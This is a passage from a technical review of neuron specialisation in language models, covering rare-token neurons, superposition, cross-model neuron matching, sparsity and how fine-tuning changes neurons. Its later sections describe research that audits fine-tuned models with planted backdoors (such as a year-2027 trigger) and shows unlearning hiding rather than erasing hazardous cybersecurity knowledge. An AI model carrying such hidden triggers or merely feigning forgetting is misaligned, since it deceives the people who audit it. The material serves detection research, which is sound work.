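Liu, Wang and Li also report in *Emergent Specialization* that rare-token neurons tend to be active together. The cosine similarity between two such neurons' activations over many contexts averaged 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. Neurons that raise the probability of rare words and neurons that lower it also had similar activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.32.

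The appendix to the same paper reports much weaker correlations, between 0.004 and 0.052 in five models. Correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation first, but cosine similarity doesn't. Two neurons that are often active can therefore have a high cosine similarity even if their activations are unrelated.

If independent neurons were either off or on at a fixed strength, the cosine between their activations would equal their activation frequency. A cosine of 0.41 with almost no correlation would then mean that the neurons were active in about 41% of the tested contexts. GELU activations vary in strength, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the neurons fire often.

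As a second test, Liu, Wang and Li counted how many independent directions it takes to explain 95% of the variation in a group's activations. For Pythia-1.4B, *Distributed Specialization* reports 0.74 directions per neuron for rare-token neurons and 0.89 for random ones. Rare-token neurons also had the lower ratio in the other models.

A group of neurons can need fewer directions because some neurons' activations vary more than others', even if the neurons aren't coordinated. For example, if one of ten independent neurons has activations with a hundred times the variance of the others, five directions are enough for the group, whereas ten equally variable independent neurons would need all ten. Influential neurons may well include some with unusually variable activations.

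The papers conclude that rare-token neurons don't form separate clusters. They base this on modularity, which measures how cleanly a group of neurons divides into subgroups with related activations. Rare-token neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 and random neurons 0.15 to 0.19, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. These results are weak evidence against clusters, because the rare-token neurons scored higher in all five models. *No Clustering, No Routing* found that rare-token neurons scored close to random neurons.

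### Heavy-tailed weights

Rare-token neurons also have unusual weights. Liu and colleagues calculated the dot products between the weight vectors of every pair of neurons in a group, and then the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If the weight vectors are unrelated and similar in size, the eigenvalues are similar too. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. A lower exponent α in this table means a heavier tail.

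| Model | Raise rare words | Lower rare words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

Every group of rare-token neurons has a heavier tail than random neurons from the same model. This difference appeared after the initial phase of training and persisted. In the theory the researchers use, values below 2 are a sign of specialisation, and only three of the ten groups have values that low.

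A few neurons with very large weights could produce the same result, because the calculation doesn't adjust for weight size. The last layer contains such neurons. Stolfo and colleagues describe "entropy neurons", which have unusually large output vectors and make the model's predictions more or less confident without favouring particular words.

All these comparisons use randomly chosen neurons as the baseline. The neurons most influential for common words would be a better baseline, because the heavy tails and similar activations could be properties of influential neurons in general.

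### Do neurons that matter for rare words fire rarely?

Neither of the two main papers reports how often rare-token neurons fire or how much gradient each one receives, so neither shows that these neurons rarely fire and therefore receive little gradient. Liu describes them as largely inactive on common words, but the evidence is again their effect on the loss. A neuron can fire strongly before a common word and barely change the loss if the model already predicts that word with confidence.

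The ablation score is biased towards neurons that fire often. Suppose a neuron has activation A on a share p of the tested tokens and zero on the rest. Replacing its activation with the mean changes it by 2p(1 − p)A on average. That is 0.5A for a neuron active on half of the tokens and about 0.02A for one active on 1%. The rarer neuron would need about 25 times as much effect per unit of activation to get the same score.

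A high-scoring neuron could still fire rarely over all text if it fired often before rare words and hardly ever elsewhere. If rare words made up 5% of the text and the neuron fired before half of them, it would fire on about 2.5% of the text. That is still far above the very low frequencies at which Adam stops compensating for infrequent firing.

A neuron can also affect rare words without detecting anything rare. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each word's score according to how common the word is. One in Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common words and raises those of rare ones, which makes the model less confident. Such a neuron would affect the loss on thousands of rare words at once. Liu, Wang and Li studied the same model and layer but don't report whether their rare-token neurons include this one.

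Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ran 512,000 tokens through GPT-2 Small and counted a last-layer neuron as active when the size of its activation exceeded 0.1. Neuron 2123, which Stolfo and colleagues had identified as an entropy neuron (one that controls the model's confidence), was active on 70.9% of tokens, and its activation exceeded 1 on 11.3%. It responds to word fragments and other places where the next token is hard to predict, so its strongest activations are selective, even though it fires often.

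Balogh also found that firing often doesn't guarantee a large effect. On the tokens where neuron 2123 was strongly active, it and four other neurons fired 90–100% of the time and supplied 54% of the layer's output. Removing all five raised perplexity by 0.2%, compared with 1.3% for removing ten neurons that fired on 35–88% of those tokens.

Rare words can also provide more gradient per occurrence than common ones. The gradient on the correct word's score is −(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives that word. It is −0.1 for a word predicted at 90% and almost −1 for one predicted at 0.1%. If 5% of words were predicted at 0.1% and the rest at 90%, that 5% would supply about a third of this gradient's total magnitude. A neuron that mattered mainly for rare words could therefore receive substantial gradient.

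GPT-2 and Pythia use plain GELU layers, which lack the second projection u and have a different leak from SwiGLU models. Results about their neurons therefore don't apply directly to current models.

Rare firing doesn't seem to keep a neuron's weights small in GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained from different random starts and found that neurons that recur across the models fire less often than others in their layer but usually have larger weights.

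Some of the difficulty with rare words arises outside the feed-forward layers. *TIDE* (2026) argues that a rare token's embedding, the vector that represents it as it enters the residual stream, receives far less gradient than a common token's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that attention heads which copy earlier text also do worse on rare tokens. A rare word may therefore be hard to predict even if the neurons that respond to it are well trained.

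Researchers could use Pythia's checkpoints and training data to test directly whether a shortage of gradient shapes rare-token neurons. They could measure each last-layer neuron's activation frequency and gradient mass at successive checkpoints, and compare rare-token neurons with those that matter equally for common words. If the hypothesis is right, the rare-token neurons should have received less gradient before the plateau formed.

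## How specialised neurons are in current models

Most of the evidence on single-word and rare-word neurons comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. In 2026, several groups studied what share of the neurons in newer or larger networks have one describable role. They disagree, partly because they measured different things.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Like most interpretability researchers at the time, Anthropic (2023) considered single neurons a poor unit of study because many are polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

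The leading explanation was superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, and a network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each appear at half strength.

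Superposition therefore works best for rare features. If three features occur independently, each on 1% of tokens, a token with one of them also has another only about 2% of the time. If each occurs on 30% of tokens, the overlap rises to about half the time. Frequency matters here because features that occur together interfere with each other, whether or not rare features also get too little gradient.

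Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If a neuron's role is an accident of training, that role should rarely reappear in separately trained models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons whose roles do reappear, which they call Rosetta neurons.

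The researchers ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first aligned the activations at the token boundaries the models share. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart. There is no minimum correlation, so some matches may be weak.

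The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion weights. In each comparison of models of similar size, the number of matches followed a power law:

matched neurons = c × (total neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has about three to five times as many matched neurons, and the matched share is between a third and a half as large. Shuffling the text positions in one model left only 20 to 100 matches, with no such trend.

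Larger models often differ from smaller ones in training as well as size. To control for this, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed.

| Weights | Neurons | Matched after 25,000 steps | Matched after 143,000 steps | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 513 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 784 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
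| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The random initialisation can determine which neuron takes on a role, as in the two-pattern model. But some roles appear in both runs, so the initialisation doesn't determine everything.

In the largest model in the table, the number of matches fell from 9,770 after 1,000 training steps to 3,787 after 10,000. Perhaps many neurons first respond to the same simple patterns and later diverge, though the counts alone can't show this.

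The matching method may also miss neurons that rarely fire. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 on the same tokens, plus unrelated background variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their correlation is 0.99 if they fire on 10% of tokens, 0.47 at 0.1%, and 0.01 at one token in 100,000. When the neurons fire rarely, most of their variance comes from the background variation, so their correlation is low even though they fire on the same tokens.

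### Are the matched neurons more selective?

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by calculating how similar each neuron's output vector is to the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They took the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme. For example, if the similarities for ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 lie ten standard deviations from the average and the rest are normally distributed, the excess kurtosis is about 1.8.

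In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average rose with model size among matched neurons but stayed low among unmatched ones. The researchers call this growing difference the neuron polarization effect.

A neuron with a low score isn't necessarily polysemantic, because a neuron can detect one narrow thing and pass the information to later neurons without making any particular token more likely.

In larger Pythia models, the text that activated matched neurons most strongly was also more often code or mathematics, relative to how common these are in the data. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mix of text, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain the shift.

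One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B was specific enough to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. Selecting the functions that activated it most gave an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means the selection contains all the JavaScript and nothing else. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected by chance.

This neuron is specialised, but it may still fire often. Code from GitHub makes up about 12% of Pythia's training text. If a tenth of that code is JavaScript, a neuron that fires throughout JavaScript is active on about 24,000 tokens in each batch of two million.

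Matched neurons also matter to the model's predictions. In Pythia-160M, setting 2,672 matched neurons (about 7% of the model's neurons) to zero raised perplexity far more than doing the same to an equal number of unmatched neurons in the same layers. The comparison didn't control for how often or how strongly the neurons fired.

### Which features get their own neuron?

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. Each feature has an importance w, which falls with its rank r as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each also has an isolation score s, which is high if one neuron represents mainly that feature and zero if the feature is mixed in with many others. The network chooses the scores to

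maximise the sum of w·log(1 + s), while keeping the sum of s below κ·N

Here N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature helps a lot at first and less once its neuron is already fairly clean. The best solution is

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and s = 0 for the rest

The cut-off r₀ and the number of features isolated well enough to produce a match both grow approximately as N^(1/β), so an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β of about 2 to 1.4.

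For example, let β = 1.5 and r₀ = 1,000, and suppose a match requires a score of at least 2. About 480 features meet this threshold. The feature ranked 900th has a score of 0.17, so it mostly shares its neurons with others. With ten times as many neurons, r₀ rises to about 4,600 and about 2,200 features meet the threshold. The 900th feature now has a score of about 10 and gets its own neuron, while features ranked after the 4,600th still share neurons.

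In this model, a feature's importance depends on both how often it occurs and how useful it is when it does. If importance were simply frequency times the average reduction in loss per occurrence, a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 and reduces loss by 2 would be as important as a feature that occurs on one token in 100 and reduces loss by 0.02. A rare feature can therefore get its own neuron if it reduces loss enough when it occurs.

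All else being equal, the model predicts that rare features share neurons. It doesn't predict that shared neurons fire rarely, because a neuron that responds to a thousand rare features can fire often.

The model also omits training and only calculates the best arrangement for a given number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues leave deriving the effect from gradient-based training to future work. A shortage of gradient would produce a similar pattern, with common features getting clean neurons first. But if rare features lacked neurons only because the network had seen too few examples, longer training should add more matches. Training the 410-million-weight Pythia model past step 25,000, until it had seen nearly six times as much text, added only 24 matches.

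This result favours limited capacity over a simple shortage of examples as the explanation. It isn't decisive, because Pythia's learning rate falls during training, so later examples change the weights less. The total could also stay stable while some neurons lose their match and others gain one.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in modern networks can be understood without the idea of superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

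These percentages are higher than the share of whole neurons with one job. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ. Counting poles separately makes sense for a SwiGLU neuron, which can either add or subtract its output vector, but it is more lenient than the usual standard.

The count also depends on how strong an activation must be to matter. One neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with this threshold, with the neuron's layer and with what counts as one thing. The 90% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

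Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

This kind of growth is consistent with how gradients are calculated. A neuron that fires on "iy" can receive gradient through its open gate on "diy". If the model represents "do it yourself" similarly, the gate may open there too. This is an inference from how gradients work, since the example shows only what the neuron fired on.

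Cammarata also trained improved versions of an early image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broad categories, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. So neurons can be more specialised in a larger network even if those in the smaller network didn't represent unrelated things.

Dravid and colleagues got a different result in other image models. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a visual feature. In larger models, more of the matched neurons met this test, but fewer of the unmatched ones did. The image networks have different architectures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

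### Removing weak activations

The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the selected experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in a layer for each token and raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

This effect isn't negligible for a language model, though Tigges and colleagues call it modest. If the original loss was 2.0, it rose by 0.058, which increases perplexity by about 6%. For comparison, the models that Lomeli and colleagues trained with ReLU throughout had held-out losses 1.8% and 3.5% higher than those trained with SiLU.

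As in the masking test, an average can hide severe damage to a few predictions. A rise of 0.058 could come from a small increase on every token, or from an increase of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest.

Ranking neurons by activation size also tends to remove cases where g and u are both negative, because SiLU(g) is never below about −0.28. A neuron with g = −1.28 would need u to be about −12.7 to match the activation of a neuron with g and u both at 2. Activations with both values negative can still carry information, as Gerstner and Schütze's neuron for "again" shows.

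Tigges and colleagues then examined what causes each neuron's activations and how they affect later neurons. They grouped the activations into modes, which are sets of cases where the neuron plays a similar computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron with one mode can still activate on texts that look different, because different texts can trigger the same computation.

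AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and two tests checked how well the descriptions explained the neurons. In the first, another model used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is easier than telling it from closely related text that doesn't activate the neuron. In the second, harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

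*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that in several kinds of language model, even neurons strongly associated with one concept also responded to others. Different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap, so looking only at a neuron's strongest activations could make it appear to respond to only one concept.

Weak activations can also contribute substantially to training, because the gradient of a neuron's output vector is proportional to its activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on 0.5% of tokens and 0.3 on another 10%, and the other factor in the gradient is the same size on all of them. The weak activations supply slightly more than half of the gradient's total magnitude, summed over tokens. Their contributions may cancel one another more than those of the strong activations do.

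### Different inputs, same output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on a model's output each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

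One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but both require the same name. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

This neuron fits the two-pattern model, in which sharing a neuron speeds up learning of the rare pattern if both patterns need the same output. Sharing a neuron with Gospel texts could therefore help a model learn facts about a little-known program.

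The 1% result doesn't measure how many neurons are polysemantic. A neuron's output vector is the same for every input, so if that vector represents one concept, the neuron contributes only that concept, even if it fires on a dozen unrelated subjects.

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons another way, by comparing their up weights with their output vectors. They call a neuron that adds more of what it detects an enrichment neuron, and one that removes what it detects a depletion neuron. Either kind is conditional if its gate weights point in an unrelated direction, so that something else determines whether the change happens.

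For example, suppose a token's residual stream has a component of 2 in some direction. An enrichment neuron with an open gate might raise it to 2.3. If the component were −2, u would change sign and the same neuron would lower it to −2.3. The two effects are opposite, but both follow the same rule of strengthening the component already present. This classification uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of text, but it also doesn't show how often the neuron fires or whether the direction corresponds to a recognisable concept.

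In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use neurons to find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, instead of fixing that number.

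In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
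| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As the share falls, the average neuron is needed on fewer tokens, but the rising number means that a complete explanation of a prediction has to cover more neurons, even if each has a simple role.

These figures also give an average activation frequency, if we count a neuron as active when the test keeps it. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is active on 21.5% of tokens. Even if a tenth of the neurons were always active, the others would average about 13%. The typical neuron in such a model therefore can't fire on just one word, but it could have a broad, describable function.

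The test may overestimate how many neurons carry useful information. It sets the weaker activations to zero, but Song and colleagues found that many SwiGLU neurons have a nonzero typical activation. Removing this constant background can hurt the model even if it contains no information about the current token. Replacing each weaker activation with the neuron's typical value instead would show how much of the loss comes from removing the background.

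inneratom-ai also recalculated the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The original test left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If it has 512 neurons, the model kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons per layer, or 18%, which matches the figure in the reply. When the group ranked all active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. That is more than the original 7.8%, but still a small share.

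Routing makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective too. The neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to their expert. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

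All of these results could depend on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the explanations on nonsense text, new patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, malicious prompts and tokens known to cause strange behaviour. Ordinary text contains few such inputs, so a neuron could have one clear function on ordinary text and behave differently on these inputs.

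### Where the two sides disagree

The reply challenges the generality of the sparsity result, but it doesn't test whether 90% of poles have one main job, which the group plans to study separately. Both findings could be correct, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if each neuron had only one job.

Whether the neuron for "John" counts as specialised depends on the test. It is polysemantic if judged by the subjects of the texts that activate it, but has one role if judged by its output. It may also have no close match in another model if that model has separate neurons for the program and the Gospel. None of these results determines how often the neuron fires.

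Cammarata's finding that nearly all neurons are understandable is harder to reconcile with Dravid and colleagues' description of a growing majority that remains polysemantic. Some of the difference could come from measuring how concentrated a neuron's output is over vocabulary tokens, which misses neurons that mainly pass information to later layers. Separately trained models could also divide the same subject differently. One model might have a neuron for cars and another for lorries, while a second model has one for old vehicles and one for new. All four neurons would be specialised, but those in one model would match those in the other poorly. Applying both methods to the same neurons would show whether the unmatched ones are less understandable.

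### Do specialised neurons fire less often or receive less gradient?

None of these results answers this question directly. Dravid and colleagues combine frequency and usefulness in a single measure of importance and don't estimate them separately. Cammarata's percentages, the modes that Tigges and colleagues describe, and Shone and Dunlap's 1% result don't compare common with rarely firing neurons. None of the results relates a neuron's number of jobs to the gradient it received.

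The closest evidence on frequency is another measurement by Dravid and colleagues, the excess kurtosis of the values entering each neuron's activation function. In Pythia, the average rose with model size for matched neurons but stayed near zero for unmatched ones. We'd expect high kurtosis from a neuron with rare, strong responses. A signal that is either off or on has an excess kurtosis of about 5 if it is on for 10% of tokens and about 95 if it is on for 1%.

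But kurtosis doesn't measure how often a neuron fires. If the inputs to a neuron's activation function are normally distributed, their excess kurtosis is zero, even if their mean is so far below zero that the neuron's gate opens on only 1% of tokens. A neuron with high kurtosis can still fire on half of all tokens, if a few of its responses are much stronger than the rest.

Percentile thresholds hide differences in how often neurons fire. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If those activations count as strong, every neuron is strongly active on about 6% of the tokens measured. A neuron that detects something present on only one token in 10,000 would still count as strongly active on about 600 in 10,000. To find out whether such neurons receive too little gradient, researchers would need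 to use a threshold that lets the frequency vary and follow the neurons through training.

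## Which neurons change when a model is trained further

Developers first train a language model on a huge and varied body of text (pretraining), then often train it further on a smaller, narrower set (fine-tuning). If a neuron detects cooking terms and the new data are all Python code, its gate may stay closed throughout fine-tuning. By the gradient argument, the neuron should then keep what it learned in pretraining.

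### What a closed gate protects

If a ReLU neuron doesn't fire on any token in the new training data, its weights get no gradient and only weight decay can change them. Fine-tuning is usually too short for decay to have much effect. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, decay shrinks a weight by 0.1% over a thousand steps.

A SwiGLU neuron still receives some gradient from tokens for which its gate is closed, and this leak may matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. During pretraining, these tokens cover nearly every subject, so their gradients tend to cancel. The tokens in a narrow fine-tuning dataset resemble one another, so their gradients are more likely to add up.

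Adam then rescales the leaked gradient. In this example, SiLU's slope multiplies a batch gradient of 0.0001 that has the same sign at every step, and Adam's ε is 10⁻⁸.

| Gate on all new tokens | Gradient of a gate weight (size) | Movement per step (learning rates) |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, g = 2 | 0.00011 | 1.00 |
| SwiGLU, g = −6 | 0.0000012 | 0.99 |
| SwiGLU, g = −10 | 0.00000004 | 0.80 |
| SwiGLU, g = −15 | 0.0000000004 | 0.04 |
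| ReLU, closed | 0 | 0 |

Under Adam, a SwiGLU neuron with its gate at −6 gets about 1% of the gradient it would get with the gate open, but its weights move almost as fast. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps would move a weight by about 0.01 if the gradient kept the same sign, which is half the size of a typical weight of 0.02. A gradient that keeps changing sign moves the weights much less. A closed gate reliably protects the neuron from change only if these small gradients cancel out or are tiny compared with Adam's ε.

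Changes in earlier layers can also open a closed gate or alter what the neuron responds to. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, many gates moved in and out of the region below −1.28, so a gate's state before fine-tuning only roughly predicts its state afterward.

LoRA is another exception because it can change a closed neuron's output vector, even with ReLU. It adds a product of two small matrices, B·A, to a frozen weight matrix. B normally starts at zero and A at random values. When LoRA adapts the output vectors, each neuron's vector changes by B times that neuron's column of A. A closed neuron sends no gradient to its column, but the column is already random, and gradients from the open neurons change B. The closed neuron's vector therefore shifts by a random mixture of the directions the open neurons have learned.

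This does not affect the closed ReLU neuron's input weights, because their change is the neuron's row of B times A, and that row stays at zero.

### Plastic and stubborn neurons

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, tested whether new facts do less damage when training writes them into little-used neurons. They mainly used GPT-2-small, but also GPT-2-xl and GPT-J-6B. They also counted units in the attention projections as neurons, so their results aren't only about feed-forward layers.

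They first trained the model on 2,000 facts and added up the size of each neuron's gradient at every step. This total is close to gradient mass, except that gradients within a batch can cancel before they count. Then they trained the model on 1,000 new facts about invented people and things, such as "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". Each time, they let only one group of neurons change:

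- plastic neurons, with the smallest accumulated gradients
- stubborn neurons, with the largest accumulated gradients
- candidate neurons, with the largest gradients on the new facts
- specific neurons, with the largest gradients on the new facts among those that aren't stubborn
- randomly chosen neurons

After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, GPT-2-small still recalled about 93% of the old facts. When only plastic neurons could change, it recalled more than 98%, even when 20,000 of them were updated. Updating randomly chosen neurons worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing fewer neurons, whatever their history. Updating stubborn or candidate neurons preserved slightly fewer old facts, which suggests that avoiding the most heavily used neurons helps a little.

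Plastic neurons were also slow to learn. Clemente and colleagues needed more of them than of stubborn, candidate or specific neurons to reach the same accuracy on the new facts. We would expect this from the gradient argument, because the old and new facts had similar wording, so a neuron that received little gradient from the old facts would probably receive little from the new ones. Specific neurons gave the best balance between learning the new facts and retaining the old ones.

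A neuron that counts as plastic in this experiment may still be important for other knowledge, such as poetry or computer code, because the gradient record covers only the 2,000 facts, not GPT-2's original training. Damage to that other knowledge wouldn't appear in the retention figures. GPT-2-xl retained the tracked facts better than GPT-2-small under all the strategies, but those facts were also a smaller part of what it had learned.

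### New facts that contradict old ones

The protection failed when new facts contradicted what the model had learned. Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on the 2,000 old facts and the 1,000 new ones, and then on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new ones. Recall of the old facts fell sharply, although none of the contradictions concerned them. This happened whichever neurons they chose, including plastic ones.

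Ten or a hundred contradictions did less damage than a thousand, but recall could still fall below 60%. GPT-2-xl and GPT-J-6B showed the same tendency. Similar problems appeared with ROME and MEMIT, two methods designed to edit facts in a model, so the effect isn't limited to this way of choosing neurons.

Longer training may explain part of the damage. When the whole network could change, it needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones. Another possible cause is that many neurons contribute to each answer. If only plastic neurons can change, the frozen ones still make the old answer more likely, and the plastic neurons have to outweigh them. If they learn to make "French" less likely in every sentence about someone's mother tongue, the model will get other people's languages wrong too.

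The frozen neurons' weights did not change during further training, but the model could no longer recall many of the old facts. Information stored in a neuron can therefore remain even when it no longer appears in the model's answers.

### Fine-tuning reuses existing neurons

In their second study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned open-weight models with the same neuron in the original model. Other researchers had trained most of these models to have a known flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining.

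A blind audit provides indirect evidence for this. The audit covered 68 LoRA adapters, 58 with a hidden behaviour and ten clean, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each set of tools.

| Auditor's tools | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
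| Model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus the model's main changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| The same, plus readings of individual neurons | 75% |

One model would discuss Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. This suggests that the neurons kept at least part of their original roles during fine-tuning, since those roles would otherwise have been a poor guide to what had changed.

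We'd expect reuse from the gradient argument, because the neurons that receive the most gradient from new data are usually the ones that already respond to something in it. Reuse could also happen because fine-tuning is short and uses small updates, which leave every neuron close to its original weights. LoRA restricts the changes further. To test the gradient explanation, we would need to measure how often each neuron fires on the new data before fine-tuning and compare this with how much its weights change.

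The neurons most obviously linked to a behaviour don't always account for most of the change in it. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* studied a model made less toxic by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Weaker activations in the most toxic neurons explained only 31.8% of the drop in toxicity.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves in place

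Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous or private knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Some of these models scored close to 25% on a standard test with four options per question, about the same as guessing. But when the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, 凤凰网 reports. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between passing a standard test of forgetting and making information hard to recover.

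This knowledge may survive because hiding an answer takes less change than erasing it. Training can lower a test score by adding something that overrides the answer, while removing most of the facts in Shone and Dunlap's companion study required changing between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. Closed gates probably don't explain the survival, because unlearning methods train on text about the subject they are meant to remove, which should open the gates of the relevant neurons and give them gradient.

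As with the contradictory facts, training changed the model's answers without erasing everything that had supported the old ones.

### Updating only selected memory slots

Some researchers restrict which parts of a model can change by using memory layers, which contain a large table of trainable entries called slots. For each token, the layer finds the few slots whose keys best match the input and adds their stored values to the result. The other slots' values get no gradient from that token, much like the neurons in an expert that the router doesn't pick.

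Even so, a slot that many subjects share would receive gradient from new data, and changing it could damage older knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) therefore ranks slots with TF-IDF, a formula from text search that favours items common in one document and rare elsewhere. In its standard form, the score is

score = share of accesses in the new data × ln(number of background batches / number that use the slot)

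For example, a slot with 5% of the new accesses that appears in all 1,000 background batches scores zero, because ln(1) = 0. A slot with 1% of the new accesses that appears in 10 of those batches scores 0.046. Training updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest.

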